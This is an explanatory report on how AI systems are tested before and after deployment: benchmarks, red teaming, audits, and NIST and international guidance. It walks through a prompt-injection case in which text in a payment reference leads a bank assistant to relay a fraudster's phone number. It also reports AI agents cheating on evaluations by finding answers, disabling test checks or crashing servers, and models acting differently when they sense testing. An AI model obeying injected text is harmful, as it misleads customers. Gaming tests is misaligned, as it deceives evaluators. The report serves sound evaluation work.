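# Red teaming and audits of AI systems before and after deployment: what NIST and international guidance asks for

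## What are benchmarks, red teaming and audits, and who issues guidance on them?

Benchmarks, red teaming and audits are ways to assess whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system works well and safely enough to release or keep in use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can compare models' scores. Red teaming is an attempt by people or programs to make a system fail, break its rules or cause harm, in order to find and fix its weaknesses. An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria that ends in a documented judgement, usually from someone independent of the developer.

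Field testing and post-deployment monitoring fill the gaps between these methods. In field testing, researchers observe people using a system in realistic conditions, without asking them to attack it. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement, continuous or periodic, of a system after it has gone into at least partial working use.

Governments and standards bodies have published guidance on benchmarks, red teaming and audits. In the United States, this guidance is voluntary and comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with no power to regulate AI companies. The European Union has binding rules.

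### One system, examined five ways

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. (The bank and its figures are invented.) It gets a large language model, an AI system that generates text, from an outside developer. Its engineers give the model the bank's help pages and connect it to customer accounts so it can look up payments and block lost cards.

The bank starts with a benchmark of 1,000 questions about fees, transfers and cards, each with a correct answer on file. One candidate model gets 94% right and another 88%, so the bank picks the first. The comparison costs little, and anyone can repeat it. But it covers only those 1,000 questions, asked one at a time in tidy English, and even a high score can mislead for technical reasons.

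Then the bank hires a red team, whose members pose as fraudsters. Most of what they try fails, but one tester sends a customer a penny and types a message into the payment's reference field, telling the customer to phone the bank's security desk urgently on a certain number. When the customer asks for a list of recent payments, the assistant treats the message as an instruction and passes the number on as the bank's own advice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The bank now knows about a weakness that the benchmark could not have revealed. It still does not know how often real criminals would try the trick, or how many other weaknesses the testers missed.

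A field test reveals a different problem. Two hundred customers use the assistant for their own affairs while researchers watch, and several ask what it would cost to repay a mortgage early. The assistant gives a correct estimate, but the customers mistake it for a binding quote. A benchmark would have marked all those answers as right, and a red team would probably not have looked for this problem, because nobody was attacking the assistant.

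After the release, staff monitor the assistant by counting complaints and reading a sample of conversations. In the fourth month, the bank changes its overdraft fees, but the assistant keeps quoting the old ones from a help page that nobody has updated. Testing before release could not have caught this fault because the fees had not yet changed.

Finally, the bank brings in an auditor, who compares what the bank did with what its own policy and a published standard call for. The auditor reads test records, interviews staff and may rerun some of the tests. In the records, the auditor finds that engineers fixed the payment-reference weakness but nobody repeated the attack to check that the fix worked. The auditor also finds that the developer replaced the underlying model with a newer version two weeks after the benchmark run, so the 94% result is for a model the bank no longer uses. An audit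 can find such problems because it examines the organisation as well as the software, though auditors differ a great deal in their independence and in the standards they apply.

### TEVV, and the line at deployment

NIST calls most of this work TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), TEVV is meant to provide evidence that a system can meet the goals of a person or organisation while keeping its negative effects small.

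Testing and evaluation are the broad words in the term, and they mean running the system and judging the results. Verification and validation are narrower, older engineering terms. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. If the bank's specification requires the assistant to transfer every customer who reports fraud to a member of staff, verification means confirming that the transfer happens, and validation means confirming that those customers get their cards blocked in time. The assistant could pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, the transfers end in a forty-minute queue.

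These terms do not yet have settled definitions. When NIST released the TEVV-Athlon draft for comment in August 2026, the first item on its list of questions was about their definitions and uses.

Official guidance also divides testing by when it happens. Pre-deployment evaluation takes place before a system is put into working use, and post-deployment monitoring covers everything later. The distinction is not always obvious. If the bank recruits volunteers and gives them dummy accounts, its field test is a pre-deployment evaluation. If it switches the assistant on for 2% of its real customers, the system is already in partial working use, so watching those customers counts as post-deployment monitoring, even though the bank may consider it a trial.

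Most AI products are deployed twice. The developer releases the model, and some months later the bank releases an assistant built on it. Just before the bank's release, the model is already deployed, perhaps to millions of users, but no customer has used the assistant. The tests that the developer ran before its own release don't cover the bank's help pages or the assistant's connection to customer accounts, which is what made the penny payment dangerous. Whenever the developer updates the model, the bank has a new system that it has not tested.

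### The several meanings of "red teaming"

Red teaming became a matter of US policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order required NIST to develop guidelines for AI red teaming, along with guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm. NIST wrote at the time that testing "needs to go beyond performance and accuracy", and it asked the public for advice until 2 February 2024.

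Some respondents told NIST that the field lacked agreed terms. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote that there were few authoritative or widely recognised definitions of the main practices. Auditing was the important exception, because general standards for conformity assessment already defined it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that practitioners were using "red-teaming" for many distinct techniques, and asked NIST to define the types and tell them apart.

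A bank could say that it had "red-teamed" its assistant if ten employees spent an afternoon typing rude questions into it, if a program generated 10,000 variations on a known attack, or if professionals spent two months imitating a fraud gang, including by phoning branch staff. These exercises would cost very different amounts and justify very different degrees of confidence. IAPS called the last kind "adversary simulation", meaning a realistic imitation of well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated attackers, and wanted NIST to include guidance on it.

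Apollo Research defines evaluation as the systematic measurement of a system's properties. It treats red teaming and benchmarking as kinds of evaluation, and evaluation as one part of auditing, which also includes checks on governance and compliance. In its account, a benchmark estimates how likely a behaviour is over a certain range of inputs, while a red team searches for a particular capability and, if it succeeds, shows that the capability exists, but not how often it would appear in ordinary use. If the bank's testers get through in 3 attempts out of 200, it does not follow that 1.5% of customer conversations will go wrong, because the testers chose their attempts in order to succeed.

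Apollo Research pointed out that when a test does not detect a property, it is hard to know whether the model lacks the property or the test was flawed.

There was also disagreement about the developer's role in red teaming. The 2023 order described AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Apollo Research argued that developers should not know the red team's methods, since otherwise they may, knowingly or not, build the system to pass the test without reducing the underlying risk. Collaboration gives the red team access to engineers who know where a system is likely to be weak, but the results are more credible when outsiders keep their methods secret. If a company says only that it "conducted red teaming", readers can't tell which approach it used.

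### NIST and its AI Risk Management Framework

NIST, founded in 1901, is the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It maintains the country's reference standards for quantities such as time and mass, and it also publishes widely used cybersecurity guidelines. It does not license AI products or fine the companies that make them, and its AI guidance is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice for a draft on benchmarking, NIST says it aims for the "voluntary adoption" of better practices.

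Voluntary guidance can become binding if others adopt it. The bank could write a NIST document into its contract with the model developer, and ignoring the document would then be a breach. Government purchasing can also give guidance force. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

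Most of NIST's later work builds on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI 100-1), which the agency published in January 2023. The framework lists outcomes for an organisation to aim at, grouped under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It does not set a pass mark or list forbidden systems.

Govern covers the organisation's policies, lines of responsibility, and plans for reviewing and eventually retiring systems. Here the bank's board names an executive to answer for the assistant and decides how much risk to accept. Map sets out the context, meaning what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. The bank might record here that people in financial distress will use the assistant, and that it must not give investment advice.

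Most testing falls under Measure. An organisation chooses its metrics, tests the system in conditions like those of its intended use, documents the test sets and tools, and keeps tracking the system's behaviour in production. Under Manage, the bank acts on the results. It decides whether the assistant should go ahead, which risks to deal with first, and how it will monitor the system and respond to incidents after release.

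NIST applies Govern throughout the other three functions, and planning for TEVV begins under Map, long before there is a finished product to test, so the functions are not steps to complete once in order.

Measure also includes a fairly weak form of independent review. One outcome is that regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. The bank could meet it with staff from another department. Anyone who wants an outside audit has to look for the requirement elsewhere or write it into a contract.

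### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

A small centre within NIST tests the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models. The centre has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after the 2023 order. President Donald Trump rescinded that order with Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The institute continued for a few months after that.

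On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. The statement also changed the centre's emphasis, directing it to concentrate its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of US adversaries.

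In the autumn of 2026 the centre was given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Little else changed on paper this time. The six tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those in Lutnick's statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still include making voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry write voluntary standards.

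The centre's tasks are clearer than its reporting line. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. There they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Sixteen days later, the centre published a new draft for public comment.

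The words "super intelligence" come from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on 29 September. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump directed every executive department and agency to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes.

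The order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The bank's assistant and a spam filter would both qualify. Outside the US government, the term usually means a hypothetical intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, but the order has no such threshold. In a NIST paper from after September 2026, the reader can take "SI systems" to mean "AI systems".

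That could change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That deadline passed at the end of November, and Giella still used the old statutory wording on 6 December.

Agencies have applied the order unevenly. By the day after the signing, NIST had renamed its 2017 general page on the subject *Super intelligence*. Giella found "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" side by side on pages of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

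### The main NIST documents

NIST usually publishes guidance as a draft, collects comments and then issues a final version, sometimes after a second draft and sometimes years later. Whether a document is final matters when someone cites it as authority. A vendor who writes "NIST requires" above a passage from the draft on benchmarking is wrong both because the document isn't final and because NIST has no power to require it.

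Among the finished documents, AI 600-1 applies the Risk Management Framework to generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. AI 700-2 reports on ARIA, a pilot exercise in which NIST combined model testing, red teaming and field testing. AI 800-3, on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its estimated accuracy on a wider population of similar questions, as the trade news site Executive Gov explained. AI 800-4 collects findings from workshops and published research on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

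The drafts include AI 800-1, on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their most capable general-purpose models. It dates from the days of the AI Safety Institute. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, commented on the first version in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), and a second draft followed in January 2025. The newest draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers human uplift studies, which are experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

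| Document | Subject | Date | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100-1 | AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Final (version 1.0) |
| AI 600-1 | Generative AI profile of the framework | July 2024 | Final |
| AI 800-1 | Managing misuse risk | January 2025 | Second public draft |
| AI 700-2 | ARIA pilot evaluation | 2025 | Final |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark evaluations | Early 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
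| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for evaluations | Early 2026 | Final |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring of deployed systems | Early 2026 | Final |
| AI 200-2 | TEVV-Athlon framework | August 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Human uplift studies | November 2026 | Initial public draft; comments open to 22 February 2027 |

The centre's news list has no announcement of a final version of AI 800-1 or AI 800-2. The uplift draft has a number from a different series, SP 2400, but NIST still lists AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 under their original numbers.

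### Bodies outside the United States

CAISI's closest international counterpart is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and now publishes shared testing practices. The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has run joint evaluations with CAISI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations should manage their AI systems. In 2023, the G7 group of large democracies agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, collects companies' reports on how they apply it. Singapore's Infocomm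 Media Development Authority, a government agency, publishes testing guides and launched AI Verify, an open-source testing toolkit. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which imposes legal duties on developers and on the organisations that use their systems.

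## Why is a benchmark score not enough?

The bank chose its model because it got 94% of 1,000 questions right. NIST was already warning about this sort of evidence in July 2024. AI 600-1, its profile for generative AI, states that giving a model exams designed for people, such as intelligence tests and professional licensing exams, does not guarantee that the system is valid or reliable in those fields. Developers at the time often announced new models with their bar exam scores. A person who can answer the bar exam's questions has usually also learned to read a contract closely and to notice when a client has left something out, but there is no reason to assume that a language model that can answer them has those skills too.

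On 30 January 2026, NIST published the AI 800-2 draft, which gives more detailed guidance on automated benchmarks, where software marks the answers. Evaluators first define what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks, then run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results. In announcing the draft, NIST acknowledged that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. It followed up in November with its draft on human uplift studies.

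*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers similar topics for third-party evaluators, who belong to neither the developer nor the organisation deploying the system. It was the Network's first such document, and its completion coincided with a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network built on AI 800-2, and the American centre had hosted its members in San Diego the previous December to discuss automated testing. NIST (2026) wrote that the consensus emerging there reflected many of the centre's own efforts. The two documents mostly agree, but because of these links their agreement is weaker support than two separate groups reaching the same view.

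The Network's document leaves out red teaming, human uplift studies, tests that need expert judges, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to do something rather than whether it can. It mostly leaves out agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many steps on their own. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it will have a carefully produced score but little help in deciding what to conclude from it. The Network suggests combining automated tests with the other kinds in a "layered" approach, but does not explain how. NIST had tried to do this in its ARIA pilot.

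### Measuring the wrong thing

Evaluators can't observe mathematical reasoning or good customer service directly, so they have to pick tasks that stand in for them. Construct validity is the degree to which those tasks measure the ability or risk in question. The Network asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, state what they have left out, and explain why they chose their tasks. It also asks them to separate skills that a test might mix up. For example, a maths test made of long English word problems also tests reading, so a model that is good at maths could fail it because its English is weak.

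The bank's benchmark has a similar weakness. It tests whether the assistant can answer questions like "What does a transfer abroad cost?" by finding a fee on a help page. It leaves out other customer service requests, like "the shop took it twice", where the assistant has to look up two payments, work out whether one is a temporary hold, and explain what will happen next.

How much evidence the bank needs beyond the benchmark score depends on what it wants to claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging the validity of AI evaluations, says that the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence has to be, and it treats several kinds of validity separately for this reason. If the bank says only that the model answered 94% of these questions correctly, the score is enough. If it says that the assistant understands the bank's products, it also needs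 to show that the questions cover them. If it says that the assistant can safely deal with customers unsupervised, the score is only a small part of the evidence it needs.

Automatic marking makes the problem worse. A program can easily check whether an answer contains "$15", but not whether the assistant explained a refused loan clearly and tactfully, so a benchmark tends to fill up with questions about fees. The Network warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score, and asks them to choose deliberately whether to automate. One option is to have a second language model mark the answers against written criteria. That model makes mistakes too, so the Network wants evaluators to compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample.

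Civil-rights groups ran into both problems when they tried out the AI 800-2 draft. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) had several language models recommend houses to prospective buyers, and checked for racial bias and for "steering", which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. Eighteen organisations, led by NFHA, wrote to NIST about the evaluation in the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator could follow the rest of the guidance perfectly and still miss the discrimination, because existing benchmarks were not designed to detect it.

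The groups asked NIST to name disparate treatment and disparate impact as kinds of discrimination to test for. Disparate treatment means the output changes when only a protected characteristic, such as race, changes in the input. The bank could test for it by sending the same mortgage question several hundred times under different names. Disparate impact means worse outcomes for a protected group even when the procedure looks neutral. It is harder to detect because the evaluator has to compare results across whole groups of customers.

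NFHA scored its housing test automatically, but people who checked the raw data by hand found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed. The test also relies on a model to do the scoring, and NFHA worried that the test would stop working if the developer withdrew that model. For fields such as housing and lending, the groups asked for benchmarks to be combined with human review, red teaming, field testing and monitoring after release. They also wanted advice on what to do when a test finds harm. The letter gives no figures for how often the models steered buyers, so it is better evidence about how to design an evaluation than about how biased the models are.

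### Good scores that do not carry over to real work

A benchmark can measure the right ability and still mislead about how a system will perform in use. External validity is how well a test result holds in real conditions. The Network advises evaluators to imitate those conditions as far as is practical, so a test for a customer-facing product should match the prompts, conversation style and difficulty that customers would bring. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires external validity. It adds that a model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

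Models with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently on real work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and Epoch marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

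None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about letting one model mark another.

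Hong, Burnham and Bye suggested in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), why a model that scores well on benchmarks may not do as well at real work. Designers often calibrate a benchmark to show progress over earlier AI systems, so a high score does not mean the model works as well as a person. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark. Epoch's tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects, require a model to gather context, use tools and work out which details matter without being told.

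Epoch's result does not show that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general, because the tasks come from one research organisation whose own staff set the standard. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark, developed with 14 specialised partners, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering.

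Even within the Epoch index, the model with the highest overall score may not be the best at the task a buyer cares about. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index with 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Lee pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. A company choosing a coding assistant by overall score would have picked the weaker one. The lesson for the bank is to test candidates on its own customers' questions, even if it can manage only a few dozen.

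### Contamination and saturation

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, so a model may have seen the questions before the test. Evaluators call this contamination. Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 questions. The model has memorised the answers to 400 of them and would get 80% of unseen questions right. It answers those 400 correctly, plus 480 of the other 600, and scores 88%. The bank cannot tell from the score alone that the model would get only 80% on questions it hasn't seen.

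Training on similar questions can also inflate a score, even if the exact questions weren't in the training data. The Network notes that familiarity with a benchmark's format may be enough to raise a score. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk, but outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes.

A benchmark can also become saturated, which means that the best models all score close to 100% and it no longer shows which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement from 2026 reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A later model could be far better at hacking and would still score 100%. A saturated test of a dangerous ability still shows that the model has the ability, but not how far it extends beyond what the test measures.

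A benchmark that is too hard is no more useful than one that is too easy, because every model fails it. Evaluators therefore have to keep replacing tests as models improve, and the US government is still commissioning new ones. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark Scale published through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

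### Prompts, settings and the number of attempts

A model's benchmark score depends on the test conditions, and small changes in those conditions can change it a lot. Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can during a test. AI 800-2 calls this "performance optimization." Evaluators reword instructions, give the model more time to reason, or let it try several times. The Network warns that without this work, they may seriously underestimate a model. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge might only mean that the model refused to answer, so the Network wants evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on.

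The rule for counting attempts can greatly change a benchmark score. Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem on each try. With one attempt per problem, it scores about 30%. Many evaluators report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. With five attempts, the model's score rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the evaluator takes the majority result of the five, the model solves a problem only when at least three attempts succeed, and its score falls to about 16%. All three scores are correct, but 83% is the relevant one for a hacker who can keep trying until something works, while 30% is more relevant for the bank's customers, who usually get a single answer.

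How a company runs a model can also affect its results. Providers may offer the same model with a lower limit on how much text it can process at once, or with its internal numbers rounded to save money, which can make it less capable. Even with the randomness setting at zero, a model may give different answers to the same question, partly because of how the provider groups requests. The Network asks evaluators to record the provider and all these settings, and to check early results against published scores.

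If evaluators try 50 versions of a prompt and report the best score, some of the improvement is luck on those particular questions. The Network calls the failure to separate tuning from reporting "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. Nobody should look at the final set until tuning is finished.

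### Models that cheat on the test

AI agents sometimes get a high score without doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of NIST's centre, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. Researchers at the centre built an AI tool to search the records of past tests for such cases. The paper divides the cases into solution contamination, where the agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic marking.

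| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type of cheating | Runs solved by cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests that mark the work | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
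| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Three of these rates are so small that the cheating would hardly change a ranking. The last is nearly one run in twenty, which is enough to matter when two models have close scores. Hamin and Edelman present all four as lower bounds, so the true rates may be higher. The rates also vary widely between benchmarks, which suggests that they depend heavily on how carefully the designers closed off shortcuts.

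Others have found larger effects. NIST's *Background* to the research describes how Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. To measure cheating, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, whose tasks had no honest solution. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These tasks are an extreme case, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary tests. But the trend is a problem for evaluators, because the most capable models are the ones they most need to measure.

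NIST judges whether a result is valid only by what the evaluator intended. If an agent takes a shortcut the evaluator didn't intend, its score is invalid even if it broke no written rule and didn't "know" the shortcut was off limits. The score is also unfair to other models, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions will score lower than one that doesn't.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the records of test runs, closing loopholes, putting clear rules in the instructions, and agreeing on which tools an agent may use in each benchmark. The Network adds that evaluators should switch off internet access where the task doesn't need it. This reduces external validity, however, because most programmers can search the web at work, so a test that forbids it measures a slightly different job.

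### What 80% on 200 questions tells you

Suppose none of this has gone wrong, and a model gets 160 of 200 questions right, or 80%. That score is still uncertain, and how uncertain depends on what the reader wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, separates two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these 200 questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the designers might have included. A buyer nearly always cares about generalised accuracy, because the buyer's own questions won't be on the test.

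For generalised accuracy, the usual formula gives a standard error, a measure of how far the result would typically move if the designers had drawn a different 200 questions:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 74% to 86%. The evaluator needs four times as many questions to halve the interval's width. If the evaluator reserved only 50 of the 200 questions for the final score, as the Network's split would suggest, the standard error would double to 5.7 points and the interval would run from about 69% to 91%.

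The interval holds only if the 200 questions are like a random sample from the wider population. It doesn't cover other kinds of questions, such as harder ones or ones in another language. The bank's own comparison looks sound in this respect. With 1,000 questions, its 94% has an interval of about 92.5% to 95.5%, and the rival's 88% has one of about 86% to 90%, so the first model is very probably better at tidy questions about fees, transfers and cards. Neither interval measures how often the message in the penny payment would trick the assistant.

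Two hypothetical models that both score 80% on a 200-question test show why the two kinds of accuracy need different calculations. The first always gets the same 160 questions right and the same 40 wrong. The second has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly on each attempt. If the evaluator runs the whole test five times and averages the results, the standard errors are as follows.

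| Quantity | Runs | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1 | 0 | 2.8 points |
| Benchmark accuracy | 5 | 0 | 1.3 points |
| Generalised accuracy | 1 | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Generalised accuracy | 5 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |

A single run measures the consistent model's benchmark accuracy exactly, so repeating the test adds no information. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the model would do as well on another 200 questions, which more runs can't resolve. The erratic model's uncertainty comes entirely from its own inconsistency, so more runs improve the estimates of both its benchmark accuracy and its accuracy on similar questions. Real models fall somewhere between the two.

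According to NIST's *New Report*, evaluators often don't make clear whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, or generalised accuracy, which covers similar questions too. The simple formula gives confidence intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. When evaluators estimate generalised accuracy instead, some differences between models are no longer statistically significant. One model may outscore another on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while it remains unclear whether it is better at science questions of that kind.

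Keller and colleagues propose a method called a generalised linear mixed model, which statisticians have long used in other fields. It works with log-odds. A model that answers correctly 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on one number for the AI model and one for the question:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

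Here p is the chance of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance on a question of difficulty 0. At difficulty 2 the log-odds fall to −0.61, a 35% chance, and at difficulty −1 the chance rises to 92%. The statistician treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates that distribution from the results of all the AI models together. Averaging p over this distribution gives a model's generalised accuracy.

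The researchers tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to those from simpler methods, but in many cases had narrower intervals. However, the method requires more assumptions. If difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, the narrow intervals could be misleading, though NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check.

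The question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond had little to do with how hard the questions were estimated to be for the 22 models. Either models and people struggle with different things, or the labels were wrong. NIST does not say which explanation is right. If models do struggle with different things, a model's success on questions that people find hard is a poor guide to whether it will answer the easy ones correctly.

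The method also separates inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. On the tables task, their results were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions. The opposite was true on the logic task, so the tables task was closer to the consistent model in the example above and the logic task to the erratic one.

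### Accuracy and reliability

The difference between those two models matters a lot to whoever runs the system. If the bank's assistant always fails on the same 40 questions, the bank can find them and pass those topics to its staff, but it can't do that if the assistant fails on a different 40 every day. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point about AI agents and asks NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal of evaluation, alongside capability.

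The study tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Its idea of reliability comes from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and has four parts. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way under the same conditions, robust if it copes with small changes in those conditions, predictable if it can tell when it is likely to fail, and safe if its failures do little damage.

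Average accuracy hides weaknesses in an agent's consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time has only about a one in six chance of succeeding five times in a row. The Princeton University researchers found that agents often dealt well with real technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Most agents could not predict which tasks they would get right. Benchmarks also usually count every error the same, so an agent that returns a date in the wrong format loses as many points as one that deletes a customer database.

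Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability barely improved. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks, and the models are now at least a year old, so the current leaders may well do better. But the results still show that a more accurate model isn't automatically more reliable, and a buyer who cares about reliability has to measure it.

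The researchers think benchmarks can do much of the measuring. They want NIST to ask evaluators to run each task several times, reword the instructions, introduce faults on purpose and ask the agent how confident it is. They also want evaluators to publish transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. In a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, transcripts showed that agents most often broke the rules by making wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores would not have revealed. Some of the benchmark's answers were also wrong, so agents that were confident and correct looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

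They also argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. An agent that is right 90% of the time might be fine if a bank employee reads every reply before it goes out. If the bank lets it answer 10,000 customers a day on its own, about 1,000 of them will get a wrong answer.

### Why evaluators still use benchmarks

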